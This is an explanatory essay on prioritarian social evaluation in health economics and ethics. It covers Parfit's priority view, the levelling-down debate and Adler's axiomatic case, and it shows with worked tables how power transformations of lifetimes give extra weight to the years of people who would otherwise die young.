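# Prioritarian social evaluation and power transformations of individual welfare: how concave weighting gives priority to early years

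## Social evaluation, concave functions and life-years: the basics

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Philosophers and economists usually express this by applying a concave function, one that rises ever more slowly, to each person's welfare and adding up the results. Health economists do the same with years of life, so ten more years count for more when they go to somebody who would otherwise die young than when they go to somebody who would already reach old age. How much more depends on the function, which is usually a power with an exponent between 0 and 1, such as the square root.

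Suppose a health service can pay for only one of two treatments. A girl will die at 10 without hers and at 20 with it. A man will die at 60 without his and at 70 with it. Both stay in full health until they die, every year is as good as every other, and the choice affects nobody else. An evaluator who adds up years of life gets a total of 80 either way, so has no reason to favour the girl or the man. An evaluator who adds up the square roots of the lifetimes gets a higher total by treating the girl.

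| Who gets the ten years | Lifetimes | Sum of years | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 and 60 | 70 | 10.91 |
| The girl | 20 and 60 | 80 | 12.22 |
| The man | 10 and 70 | 80 | 11.53 |

The girl's ten extra years raise the sum of square roots by 1.31, while the man's raise it by only 0.62. His treatment would have to add about 22 years, extending his life to 82, to match her gain. If it added thirty, the rule would favor treating him, because it gives the shorter-lived person extra weight but not absolute priority.

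### The transformation function and its exponent

A *distribution* is a list of what each person in a population has, such as lifetimes of 20 and 60 years. A *social evaluation function* is a rule that gives each distribution a number, with higher numbers for better distributions. (Welfare economists generally call it a "social welfare function".) Only the order of the numbers matters, so applying a strictly increasing function to the whole score leaves the ranking unchanged, as Hougaard, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal (2012) point out in *A new axiomatic approach to the evaluation of population health*. Adding the years first and then taking the square root of the total gives √80 for both the girl's treatment and the man's, so the two still rank equally. Taking the square root of each lifetime *before* adding gives the girl priority.

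The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) sets this rule beside the utilitarian one. Write w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ for the lifetime welfare of each of n people. Utilitarians rank distributions by

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

and prioritarians by

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where g is the *transformation function*. It has to be strictly increasing, so that more welfare for anyone always raises the score, and *strictly concave*, so that each further equal step raises it by less. The formal condition for strict concavity is that g(λx + (1 − λ)y) is greater than λg(x) + (1 − λ)g(y) for any two different levels x and y and any λ between 0 and 1. In words, the value of a mixture exceeds the mixture of the values. Lifetimes of 10 and 70 have an average of 40. The square root of 40 is 6.32, while the average of √10 and √70 is only 5.76, so two lives of 40 years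 score higher than one of 10 and one of 70, even though the total number of years is the same.

Many functions meet these conditions, so prioritarianism is a family of rules that differ in how much priority they give to the worse off. If g is almost linear, the ranking is nearly utilitarian. At the other extreme, *Prioritarianism in Practice* (Adler and Norheim, 2022) places rankings close to absolute priority for the worst off. Under absolute priority, the smallest gain to the worst-off person would outweigh any gain to people who are better off.

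The *power transformation* is g(t) = t^γ, with the exponent γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 in the prioritarian case. The square root is γ = 0.5. At γ = 1 the evaluator simply adds up life-years. The lower γ is, the more the curve bends and the greater the priority given to early years. Hougaard and colleagues define their power measures for any positive γ, but an exponent above 1 reverses the priority. With squares (γ = 2) instead of square roots, the girl's ten years would add 300 to the score and the man's 1,300.

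Economists often describe the same curve by its *inequality aversion*, ε (epsilon), which equals 1 − γ, so an exponent of 0.8 is an inequality aversion of 0.2. The ε version comes from a 1970 article by the economist Anthony Atkinson on measuring income inequality, in which each person's income y contributes y^(1 − ε)/(1 − ε) to the total. For ε below 1, dividing by 1 − ε rescales the total without changing the ranking. The Atkinson family also includes ε = 1, where the logarithm replaces the power, and higher values, where the exponent is negative. When ε is 1 or more, a lifetime of zero no longer has a finite score. Adler and Norheim, however, write γ for inequality aversion itself, so their γ of 0.2 corresponds to an exponent of 0.8.

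### Welfare, years and healthy years

An evaluator also has to decide what to put into the function. The candidates in the literature are lifetime welfare, length of life, and health-adjusted length of life.

Philosophers mostly use "welfare" to mean overall lifetime welfare, which includes whatever makes a life go well for the person who lives it. A measure of it must let us compare people's welfare levels and the sizes of their gains, since without comparable gains neither the utilitarian nor the prioritarian sum is well defined. A power function also needs a meaningful zero, because moving the zero of the welfare scale changes how strongly the curve bends between two given people. Life-years meet these requirements easily, since everyone agrees on what a year is and on what a lifetime of zero years is, but a count of years leaves out how the person spent them.

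Health-adjusted length of life is a compromise that accounts for illness and disability but leaves out income, friendship and most other things that matter to people. Adler and Norheim attribute its popularity partly to practical and institutional reasons. A health service has a limited budget and a duty to improve health, and the questions it faces, such as where to rank a costly new drug, are framed in terms of health.

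The standard unit is the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a health weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. For example, half a year in full health and a whole year at a weight of 0.5 both equal half a QALY (EUPATI, *How to Calculate QALYs*). Researchers first developed the unit for cost-effectiveness analysis, where a decision-maker divides scarce money among competing health programmes (Weinstein, Torrance and McGuire 2009, *QALYs*). Hougaard and colleagues represent a person as a pair (a, t), a health state a that lasts for t years. The person contributes q(a)t to the total, where q(a) is the weight of the state.

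A woman who lives for 40 years with chronic pain that has a weight of 0.5 has 20 QALYs. Ten years with the same pain would have given her 5, since this formula makes the value of time in a given state proportional to its length. But she might think 40 years with the pain as good as 25 in full health, because she would learn to live with it, and ten years with the pain as good as only 4. The *healthy years equivalent*, or HYE, is the number of years in full health judged as good as a given life in worse health, so hers would be 25 for the long life and 4 for the short one.

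Mehrez and Gafni (1989), in *Quality-adjusted Life Years, Utility Theory, and Healthy-years Equivalents*, proposed the HYE because QALYs do not come directly from the individual's utility function and so only partly reflect that person's preferences. In *The Healthy-years Equivalents* (1991), they described how to measure it with two questions about lotteries. The patient first says what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as the life in question, and then how many certain years in full health would be as good as that gamble. Hougaard and colleagues instead define the HYE, written f(a, t), as the number of healthy years that a social planner would accept in exchange for the pair (a, t), and they assume nothing about what the patient prefers.

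Where the exponent goes also matters. Hougaard and colleagues define a "power QALY" measure as the sum of q(a)t^γ, which applies the exponent only to the years, and a "power HYE" measure as the sum of f(a, t)^γ, which applies it to the whole health-adjusted figure. With γ = 0.5, the woman with forty years at a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.5 × √40 = √10, or 3.16, to the power QALY sum, the same as somebody who lived ten years in full health. If the evaluator computes her 20 QALYs first and then takes the root, she contributes 4.47, the same as somebody who lived twenty years in full health. Replacing her health weight of 0.5 with its square root, 0.71, turns the first result into the second. But a health service that has taken the 0.5 from an existing table of weights cannot make that change, and it will get different rankings from the two formulas, even though both could be described as "a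 power of QALYs".

Who counts as worse off can also depend on whether we measure length of life, health or overall welfare. Suppose a man lives to 60 at a health weight of 0.5, and a woman dies at 40 after a life in full health. She is worse off in length of life, with 40 years against his 60, but he is worse off in QALYs, with 30 against her 40. If he was rich and had many friends while she was poor and alone, she may again be worse off in overall welfare. A concave function gives priority to whoever has the lower number, even if that number leaves out something that matters.

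### Diminishing usefulness and diminishing moral weight

Concave curves are familiar in economics for a different reason, the diminishing marginal utility of resources. A thousand pounds does more for a poor person, who spends it on food, than for a rich person, who hardly notices it. Utilitarians have long used this to argue for sharing resources more equally. They need no transformation function, since the poor person's gain in welfare really is larger.

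The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose 1991 Lindley Lecture made the priority view a central topic in ethics, added a second claim, that "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance". On this view, when two people would gain the same amount of welfare, the gain to the worse-off person matters more. Parfit noted that the two claims differ in kind. That extra resources bring less and less welfare is an empirical generalisation with exceptions. Some people who are already well off would gain more welfare from an extra resource than people who are badly off, and in those cases a utilitarian would give it to the better off. The moral claim has no such exceptions, because it is not about how much anyone gains.

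Two reasons for giving priority to early years are easy to confuse, because a year of life can be treated as a resource or as a stand-in for welfare. Someone might treat the girl before the man because the years from 10 to 20 are better for her than the years from 60 to 70 are for him, which a utilitarian can accept. A prioritarian would treat her first even if the two decades were equally good for the people who live them. In the opening case, every year is equally good, to isolate this second reason. The formula t^γ is compatible with either reason. Hougaard and colleagues trace power functions of QALYs to 1980 work on individuals' preferences over their own health, which does not address the distribution of years between people.

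Both effects can be present at once. If a lifetime of t years yields welfare of t^0.8, and the evaluator takes the square root of welfare, the result is t^0.4. Someone who saw only the exponent of 0.4 could not tell how much of the concavity came from the way welfare depends on years lived and how much from the evaluator's moral judgement.

The economist and philosopher John Broome has also questioned whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism at all. Any prioritarian sum becomes a plain utilitarian sum if the transformed numbers g(w) are called "welfare". The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a measure of welfare has to be plausible independently of any view about which distribution is best. The renamed scale fails that test in the case of the girl and the man, because it makes ten years worth more than twice as much to her as to him, although the case says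 that the years are equally good for both. The reply looks right, but it means that prioritarians need a way of measuring how much people gain that does not already include the priority.

### Two meanings of "early years"

Hansen, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal (2024), in *Productivity and quality-adjusted life years*, write that a power transformation gives "more weight to the initial years". This can mean the first years of any life, even one that lasts to 90, or the years of people who die young. The two meanings coincide when the evaluator transforms whole lifetimes, counted from birth. Everyone's first years fall on the steepest part of the same curve, so an extra year adds more for people who would otherwise die young. An extra decade for a girl who would otherwise die at 10 counts for more than one for a man who would otherwise die at 60, because the curve is steeper between 10 and 20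 than between 60 and 70.

The transformation applies to a person's lifetime total, so a life of 80 years counts as the square root of 80 regardless of which years were happiest. Giving priority to early years therefore does not imply that childhood is the best part of life, or that a year at age 5 is worth more to a person than a year at 50.

The two meanings no longer coincide when t stands for something other than a whole lifetime. Hougaard and colleagues allow t to be the years a person has left, or the time in a given health state that results from an intervention. The "first" years are then the first from now, or the first after treatment, whatever the patient's age. If t is remaining years, a man of 70 with five years left is worse off than a child of 10 with twenty left, so the square root that favoured the girl over the man of 60 now gives the old man priority over the child.

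## Parfit's and Adler's case for giving priority to the worse off

Parfit's 1991 lecture, published in 1995 as *Equality or Priority?*, starts from an example by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel imagines having two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. The family can move to the city, where the disabled child can have special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child will flourish. Nagel stipulates that the healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city, but he still thinks it more urgent to help the disabled child.

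Parfit puts the healthy child at 20 and the disabled child at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian picks the suburb, because the total there is 34 rather than 30. Someone who picks the city accepts a smaller total of benefits because of who receives them, and most of the lecture is about what could justify that choice.

The numbers stand for benefits, not money, so a person who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as one who rises from 9 to 10. We need this assumption to ask whether the same benefit matters more when a worse-off person gets it. Parfit understands benefits broadly, so they can include better health or a longer life. He sets aside cases where somebody deserves more or already has a special claim.

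### Equality and levelling down

One reason to choose the city is that it leaves the children more equal. Parfit distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian who might give this reason. *Telic* egalitarians think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, even if those people live in different centuries. *Deontic* egalitarians think we should sometimes aim for equality for some other moral reason, usually justice, and they object to how an inequality came about. Suppose we are about to share out some goods equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. A telic egalitarian has a reason to gather them up and share them again, but a deontic egalitarian who cares only about favouritism has none, because the inequality did not come from favouritism.

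Telic egalitarians face what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be an improvement in at least one way, however it comes about. A disaster that brought the better off down to everybody else's level, and helped nobody, would then be good in one way. So would blinding the sighted without helping the blind. Telic egalitarians usually care about total welfare too, so they can say that such changes are terrible overall, but this does not answer the objection that the changes are not good in any way. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

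Deontic egalitarians avoid the objection because they do not think inequality itself is bad. But they have trouble with another of Parfit's examples, the Divided World. Half of humanity lives on each side of an ocean, and neither half knows that the other exists. In one version, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. The unequal world has the higher average, 150 against 140, yet we may think it worse. A telic egalitarian can explain why, but a deontic egalitarian cannot, because nobody has treated anybody unjustly. Envy and domination cannot explain it either, since the two halves have never met.

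### The priority view

Parfit's alternative, the priority view, can explain the Divided World without treating equality as good in itself. In that case, moving to equality raises each person at 100 by 40 and lowers each person at 200 by 60. The smaller gain can count for more than the larger loss because it goes to people who are worse off.

The priority a person receives depends on their absolute level of welfare. Parfit compares this with altitude. People high up a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, helping a person at 100 would be just as urgent if nobody were at 200. The ocean therefore makes no difference, and a prioritarian sees nothing good in levelling down, since it harms some people and benefits nobody.

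For simplicity, Parfit assumes that whoever is worse off now is also worse off over their whole life, so his examples do not show whether priority should depend on current or lifetime well-being.

### Adler's claims across outcomes

Parfit gave no formula, but Matthew Adler, who teaches law, economics and philosophy at Duke University, has argued for one at length. Adler treats each possible result of a policy as a list of "bundles", one for each person. A bundle describes how long the person lives and what each period of the life contains, such as income, health and leisure. A measure of well-being turns each bundle into a single number for the whole lifetime, and the list of these numbers is a *vector*. Earlier health economists used QALYs for these numbers. Adler and others now use well-being, so that someone who is poor as well as ill counts as worse off than someone who is only ill.

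Adler compares two vectors by looking at people's claims. A person has a claim in favour of whichever outcome is better for her, and no claim if the two are equally good for her. Suppose Iris is at 10 and Juan at 2 in one outcome, and Iris is at 7 and Juan at 5 in another. Iris has a claim to the first outcome and Juan to the second, and each has three units at stake. Their claims are equal if only the size of the gain counts, but if a person's level also counts at all, Juan's claim is stronger and moving the three units from Iris to Juan is an improvement. This is the *Pigou–Dalton transfer principle*: an equal transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person that narrows the gap between them, and affects nobody else, makes things better.

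A utilitarian can reply that the level has no influence. The argument will therefore be more persuasive to people who already find Nagel's example compelling.

Adler also uses claims to defend *separability*, the axiom that people unaffected by a choice do not influence how its options are ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates what can happen without this axiom. A policy would raise Able's welfare from 50 to 54, lower Baker's from 100 to 90, and leave Rick, who lives far away, unaffected. An evaluator weights people by rank, counting the worst off of the three people three times, the middle one twice and the best off once. If Rick is at 70, the policy raises the score from 390 to 392. If he is at 10, it lowers the score from 230 to 228. The evaluator therefore has to know Rick's welfare to judge a policy that affects only Able and Baker. In Adler's terms, Rick has no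 claim, and it is hard to see why his welfare should strengthen anyone else's claim. Parfit had made a similar objection to rules that rank outcomes by average welfare, arguing that research in Egyptology should not affect whether we have children.

Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, thinks that how well off people are relative to others should sometimes affect whom we help. In Lange's example, a parent is equally likely to have the twins Anne and Betty or the twins Chloe and Daisy. On a scale where 1 is full health, Anne and Chloe would each be at 0.5 without treatment and 0.7 with it. Betty would be at 0.2 and Daisy at 1 wherever the parent lives. Anne's treatment is on the coast and Chloe's is in the mountains, and the parent has to move before knowing which pair will arrive. A prioritarian has no preference between the two places. Lange would go to the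 mountains, because Chloe would be worse off than her sister while Anne would be better off than hers.

The case has some appeal, but that may be because we picture sisters growing up side by side. If Daisy lived on another continent and Chloe never heard of her, Daisy's perfect health would be an odd reason to treat Chloe first.

### From the axioms to a concave sum

In their introduction to *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Adler and Norheim restate Parfit's position using the Pigou–Dalton, separability and *Pareto* axioms. Under *Pareto*, an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. To derive a formula from these axioms, they also need a complete ranking, measurable well-being and two more axioms. Under *anonymity*, it makes no difference which person has which level of well-being. Under *continuity*, an outcome that is better than another stays better after any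 small enough change in people's levels.

The derivation runs as follows. In a population of three or more, separability and continuity, given Pareto, imply that we can score an outcome by adding up a separate amount for each person. Anonymity lets us use the same function for everybody, so the score is g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ). Pareto makes g increasing. Now take two people at different levels x and y and move both to the halfway point. This is a Pigou–Dalton transfer, so it must raise the score:

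2g((x + y)/2) > g(x) + g(y).

A continuous function that satisfies this for every pair of different levels is strictly concave.

All the rules in the table below satisfy Pareto and anonymity. *Leximin* is the rule that gives absolute priority to the worst-off person affected.

| Rule | Pigou–Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sum weighted by rank | Yes | No | Yes |
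| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sum of concavely transformed welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Continuity seems like a technical condition, and its defenders mostly support it by arguing against leximin, which violates it. Suppose Darsh and a thousand other people have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh, who also gets tension headaches, is slightly worse off than the others. Under leximin, we should stop Darsh's headaches from getting a little worse before we cure the other thousand people. Few people would accept that. But some rules violate continuity without being so extreme, such as a concave sum that uses a second concave function to break ties. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet examined how attractive these rules are.

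### Temkin's defence of equality

Larry Temkin is a telic egalitarian who accepts that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he traces the objection's force to an assumption he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody in any respect. He thinks this assumption is false and gives two main counterexamples.

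In one example, a generation can use up its resources and have children now, or save resources and have children a few years later who will live better. The later children would be different people. Using up the resources is therefore worse for nobody, since the parents gain and the children they have would otherwise never have existed. Most of us still think it is the worse policy. In the other example, the worst murderers enjoy a better afterlife than the saints. Temkin thinks this is bad even if no saint knows or minds. John Broome answered that it is bad for the saints, because they suffer an injustice. Temkin then changed the example to include only murderers, all faring far better than they deserve. If that is unjust, it is hardly bad for the murderers. Broome replied that there is no injustice without saints to compare them with.

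If something can be bad without being bad for anyone, inequality may be an example. Temkin agrees that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is blind. He still does not think anyone should be blinded, because "equality is not all that matters. But it matters some."

Prioritarians can give up the Slogan and keep the levelling-down objection. Parfit thought the Slogan had less force than the judgement about levelling down and could not be used to support it. Someone may agree that it would be good for murderers to get what they deserve and still see nothing good in levelling down by blinding people. Temkin has shown that the objection does not follow from an obvious principle. The remaining disagreement is about cases, which he and Parfit's followers judge differently.

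He takes another argument from the philosopher Ingmar Persson. Because prioritarians give equal gains unequal weight, they too reject the idea that an outcome is better only to the extent that people benefit. That is true, but they can still hold that an outcome is better only if somebody benefits. Levelling down violates this weaker idea.

Persson also argued that prioritarians must accept that levelling down is good in one respect, because it removes the benefits with the least moral value and so raises the average value of those that remain. Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, replies that levelling down might also raise people's average height, and that prioritarians care about neither average, only about total moral value. Weber seems right. If we measure that total by summing the square roots of lifetimes, cutting lifetimes of 10 and 70 years to 10 years each lowers it from 11.53 to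 6.32.

Egalitarians can use the same sum, however. According to a theorem described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, any ranking that satisfies Pigou–Dalton, continuity, Pareto and anonymity can be written as total welfare minus some measure of inequality. With square roots, lifetimes of 10 and 70 are as good as two lifetimes of about 33.2. The first pair totals 80 and the second 66.5, so the measure of inequality is the difference, 13.5. Levelling down to 10 and 10 reduces this measure to zero and the total to 20. A telic egalitarian thinks the fall in inequality is good in itself, while a prioritarian thinks it is a by-product of the arithmetic. They still rank every pair of outcomes the same way, so a health service could adopt the square root without deciding which of them is right.

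### Does welfare have a scale of its own?

Broome's other objection, that prioritarians are only utilitarians with renamed units, threatens the formula itself. To answer it, prioritarians need a measure of gains that does not already include priority for the worse off.

Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, calls this the "content problem" and distinguishes two responses. "Primitivist" prioritarians treat the quantity of well-being as a basic notion that needs no further definition. "Technical" prioritarians use von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a scale built from choices between gambles. Suppose a woman thinks that 35 years of life for certain and an even chance of 20 or 60 years are equally good. On this scale, 35 lies halfway between 20 and 60, so the fifteen years from 20 to 35 count as much as the twenty-five from 35 to 60. The earlier years may really be better for her, or she may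 just dislike risk. If disliking risk can affect the scale in this way, equal steps on it need not be equal benefits, and Parfit's claim was about equal benefits. Greaves argues that the ordinary intuition of priority does not support the Technical version, and calls the turn to this scale "a retrograde step".

Adler replies to Broome that a measure of well-being has to capture the size of gains as well as the order of lives. Take three lives with welfare of 9, 16 and 25, whose square roots are 3, 4 and 5. On the original numbers, the step from 16 to 25 is larger than the step from 9 to 16, but on the square roots the two steps are equal. The two scales give different relative sizes for the same gains, so at most one of them can be right, and the prioritarian may not swap one for the other. If there are enough different outcomes to compare, an ordering of gains by size determines the numbers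 completely except for the unit and zero, as a note in *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* explains for comparisons within one person's life.

This works only if there are facts about the size of gains. Adler leaves open whether those facts depend on people's experiences, their preferences or a list of objective goods. Someone who doubts that we can compare one person's gain with another's will not be convinced, but cannot be a utilitarian either. The objection therefore favours utilitarians only if they can measure gains in a way that prioritarians cannot.

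The choice of zero is a harder problem, because power functions depend on it. In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel (2021) considers an evaluator who sets the zero at the lowest level that anyone could have in the available options. Ann and Bob are equally miserable. We can give each of them one unit, which the evaluator records as (1, 1), or give Bob three, recorded as (0, 3). The square roots add up to 2 and 1.73, so the evaluator helps both. Suppose a third option, which nobody wants, would make each of them 100 units worse off. Adding it lowers the zero by 100 units, so the first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103). The sums are now 20.10 and 20.15, and the evaluator helps only Bob. It is absurd for an option that nobody wants to change the decision, so the zero must be set another way. A common proposal is to set it at a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding, but then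 a life of unrelieved suffering has negative welfare, and a negative number has no real square root.

### Whether counting in years avoids the problem

Lifetimes counted in years avoid all of these measurement difficulties, because their unit and zero are not in dispute and no lifetime is negative. Changing from years to months multiplies every square root by about 3.46 and leaves the ranking unchanged. When an evaluator takes the square root of a lifetime, we know exactly which quantity is being transformed, and √t can't be mistaken for just another way of counting years.

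The same difficulty arises when we ask why years should have diminishing weight. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, states the transfer principle for any type of good, so an evaluator can apply it to years. But Parfit's and Adler's arguments for it concern benefits. They apply to years only if a year is an equal benefit whoever gets it and if shorter-lived people are worse off.

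Suppose each year after 60 were twice as good as each year before 60. If five years were taken from a man who would live to 80 and given to a woman who would die at 40, he would lose twice as much welfare as she gained. The transfer would be equal in years but not in welfare, so the Pigou–Dalton principle for welfare would not cover it. Measuring in years gives a clear scale, but anyone who does so has to show separately that years are a good guide to how well off people are.

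### How concave the function has to be

Someone who accepts the axioms must use a strictly concave function, but there are infinitely many of those. The square root is one example, and 1 − e^(−w), which is not a power, is another. Adler prefers the Atkinson family, but Nebel points out that Adler needs a sixth axiom to single it out, and even that axiom leaves the exponent open.

Parfit's examples show how much the exponent matters. Each number in the table is the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the distribution in his example. This assumes his figures are measured from a meaningful zero.

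| Function | City (20 and 10) | Suburb (25 and 9) | Half at 100, half at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (no priority) | 15 | 17 | 150 |
| √w | 14.6 | 16 | 145.7 |
| log w | 14.1 | 15 | 141.4 |
| −1/w | 13.33 | 13.24 | 133.3 |

The square root ranks the suburb above the city, and the unequal world above one where everyone is at 140. So does every other exponent between 0 and 1, and even the logarithm. Of the functions in the table, only −1/w (an exponent of −1) ranks both the city and the equal world higher, and in Nagel's case it does so narrowly. Someone who finds Nagel's choice obviously right on these numbers therefore has a reason to reject the exponents most common in the literature on life-years.

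It is not a strong reason, because Parfit warned that his figures look more precise than they are, and he never said where their zero lies. If the zero in the Divided World were at 90, people at 100 would be 10 units above it and people at 200 would be 110 above. Under the square root, the unequal world would then be equivalent to everyone having 46.6 units, which is worse than the equal world, where everyone has 50. Parfit did not try to say how much priority the worse off should get, and thought that we "must simply use our judgement".

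## How a power function weights the first years of a life

Anyone choosing an exponent by judgement needs to know what each value implies. Let t be the length of a person's whole life, spent in full health. The person contributes t^γ to the total, so we can see the effect of γ from how much an extra period of life adds.

### The weight of a little more time

Suppose a treatment extends a life very slightly, by a week or a month. What it adds to the total, per year gained, is the slope of the curve at t, which is the derivative of t^γ:

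γt^(γ − 1).

The *marginal weight* of time for somebody who would otherwise live t years is γt^(γ−1). Because γ − 1 is negative, the weight falls as the lifetime gets longer. With γ = 0.5 it equals 1/(2√t), which is 0.158 for a girl who would die at 10 and 0.065 for a man who would die at 60. An extra week for her therefore counts about 2.4 times as much as an extra week for him.

Only the comparison matters, since rescaling every score leaves the ranking unchanged. If two people would live t₁ and t₂ years, the marginal weight of the first person's time relative to the second's is

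(t₂/t₁)^(1 − γ).

This ratio depends on how many times longer one life is than the other, not on the difference in years. With the square root, time for someone who would die at 10 counts 1.41 times as much as time for someone who would die at 20, and the same is true of 40 and 80. For 70 and 80 the ratio is only 1.07, although the gap is ten years, as it is between 10 and 20. This dependence on proportions comes from one of the axioms behind the formula. Halving a lifetime multiplies the weight by 2^(1 − γ), which is 1.15 at γ = 0.8 and 1.74 at γ = 0.2.

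### The share of the first years

If we add up the marginal weights from birth to age s, we get s^γ, which is the score of a life that ends at s. In a life of T years, the first s years therefore carry the share

s^γ/T^γ = (s/T)^γ.

The first 20 years of an 80-year life account for 25% of its value at γ = 1, 33% at γ = 0.8, 50% at γ = 0.5 and 76% at γ = 0.2.

Under a square-root transformation, the first 20 years of an 80-year life carry 50% of its value, because √20 is half of √80. The evaluator is therefore indifferent between an outcome in which one person lives to 80 and another dies at birth, and an outcome in which both live to 20, even though the second contains half as many years of life.

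A life reaches half the value of an 80-year life after 80 × 0.5^(1/γ) years. This is 40 years at γ = 1, about 34 at γ = 0.8, 20 at γ = 0.5 and only two and a half at γ = 0.2. Objections to the formula that involve very short lives start from results like the last one.

Hansen and colleagues (2024) note that doubling a lifetime in the same health doubles its contribution to the standard measures. Under a power function with exponent γ, doubling the lifetime multiplies its contribution by 2^γ, an increase of 74% at γ = 0.8, 41% at γ = 0.5 and 15% at γ = 0.2.

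The shares depend on where the count begins. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, list the choice of a scale with a fixed zero among the ethical decisions behind the Atkinson form. For lifetimes, the obvious zero is birth. If an evaluator counted from conception instead, adding nine months to every life, then under the square root the first year after birth would carry 5.6% of the value that accrues between birth and 80, rather than 11.2%, and the first 20 years would carry 45% rather than 50%. The choice of zero greatly affects comparisons that involve infants but makes little difference between adults.

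### Ten more years for a child and for a 60-year-old

Real treatments often add years rather than weeks, and the slope at the starting point then overstates the priority. Suppose a boy would die at 5 without treatment and at 15 with it, while a woman would die at 60 without treatment and at 70 with it. With γ = 0.5, his ten years add

√15 − √5 = 1.64

and hers add

√70 − √60 = 0.62.

The boy's gain from living to 15 instead of 5 counts 2.6 times as much as the woman's gain from living to 70 instead of 60. The ratio of their marginal weights at 5 and 60 is higher, at 3.5, because the boy's marginal weight falls to 58% of its starting value by 15, while the woman's hardly changes between 60 and 70. An evaluator who applied the starting weights to the whole decade would therefore treat the boy rather than three women like her, even though the three women's combined gain counts for more when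 calculated correctly.

Hansen, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal (2026) point out in *Integrating equity and productivity in health evaluation* that the relative marginal weight on the shorter lifetime grows without bound as that lifetime approaches zero, while the value of any fixed gain stays finite. A gain of Δ years for somebody who would otherwise live t years adds (t + Δ)^γ − t^γ, which tends to Δ^γ as t approaches zero.

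The table shows both effects for γ = 0.5. The comparison in each row is with the woman who would die at 60.

| Lifetime without treatment | Relative weight of a very small gain | Relative weight of ten more years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 1 year | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 years (about five weeks) | 24.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 years (under four days) | 77.5 | 4.9 |
| 0 | no limit | 5.1 |

Ten more years for a newborn can never count more than 5.1 times as much as ten more years for the woman, because the curve is extremely steep only in the first days of life. Its slope falls to 0.5 by the end of the first year, and most of the ten-year gain comes from the flatter part of the curve.

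This limit exists only because γ is above zero. If the evaluator used the logarithm, ten more years would add log((t + 10)/t), which grows without bound as t approaches zero. Ten more years for a newborn could then outweigh the same gain for any number of people aged 60, if the newborn would otherwise die soon enough. Hansen and colleagues exclude the logarithm and negative exponents because their model includes lifetimes of zero.

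The limit is less reassuring for small gains. An extension of Δ years from zero has a value of Δ^γ/Δ per year gained, which rises as Δ gets smaller. With the square root, one day of life for a baby who would otherwise die at birth adds 0.052 to the score. A treatment would have to give the woman of 60 nearly ten months to add as much. Hansen and colleagues are right that the value of gains on the scale of most health policies stays finite, but it can still be very large relative to the time gained.

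### The weights as a discount rate

Economists often reduce the weight of later years by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, which they call a *discount rate*. We can describe the power function in the same terms by asking how fast the marginal weight falls as t rises. The logarithm of the weight is log γ − (1 − γ)log t, and its slope is −(1 − γ)/t. The weight therefore falls at a rate of

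(1 − γ)/t

per year. At γ = 0.5 this is 5% a year at age 10 and 1% a year at age 50. A little more time for someone who would die at 11 counts roughly 5% less than for someone who would die at 10, but the difference between dying at 51 and dying at 50 is only about 1%.

An ordinary discount rate, constant at about 3% a year from birth, would give the first 20 years half the value of an 80-year life, as the square root does. But the first year would carry about 3% of the total, compared with 11% under the square root, and a year at 80 would count 12% as much as a year at 10, compared with 35%. A power function therefore puts more weight than the constant rate on the very beginning of life, and weights middle age and old age more equally.

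The next table gives the results for four values of γ. In the rows that compare people, the standard is the person who would die at 60.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the first year in an 80-year life | 1.3% | 3.0% | 11% | 42% |
| Share of the first 20 years in an 80-year life | 25% | 33% | 50% | 76% |
| Years that carry the first half of its value | 40 | 34 | 20 | 2.5 |
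| Weight of a very small gain at 10, relative to 60 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Ten more years at 5, relative to 60 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Ten more years at birth, relative to 60 | 1 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 22 |
| Implied discount rate at age 10 | 0% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Implied discount rate at age 50 | 0% | 0.4% | 1% | 1.6% |

An exponent of 0.8 makes a modest difference in every row. At 0.2, the results depend heavily on whether the comparison involves a child of 5 or a newborn. Two evaluators who agree about children and adults could still disagree sharply about infants, so a survey about adults alone would be a poor way to estimate the exponent for a whole life.

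### A weight between people, not impatience

Hansen and colleagues describe the power function as expressing the "diminishing marginal value of additional years". As in the case of the girl and the man, every year here is equally good for whoever lives it, and the weight depends only on how long each person lives. The phrase therefore does not describe impatience, which makes people care less about distant years.

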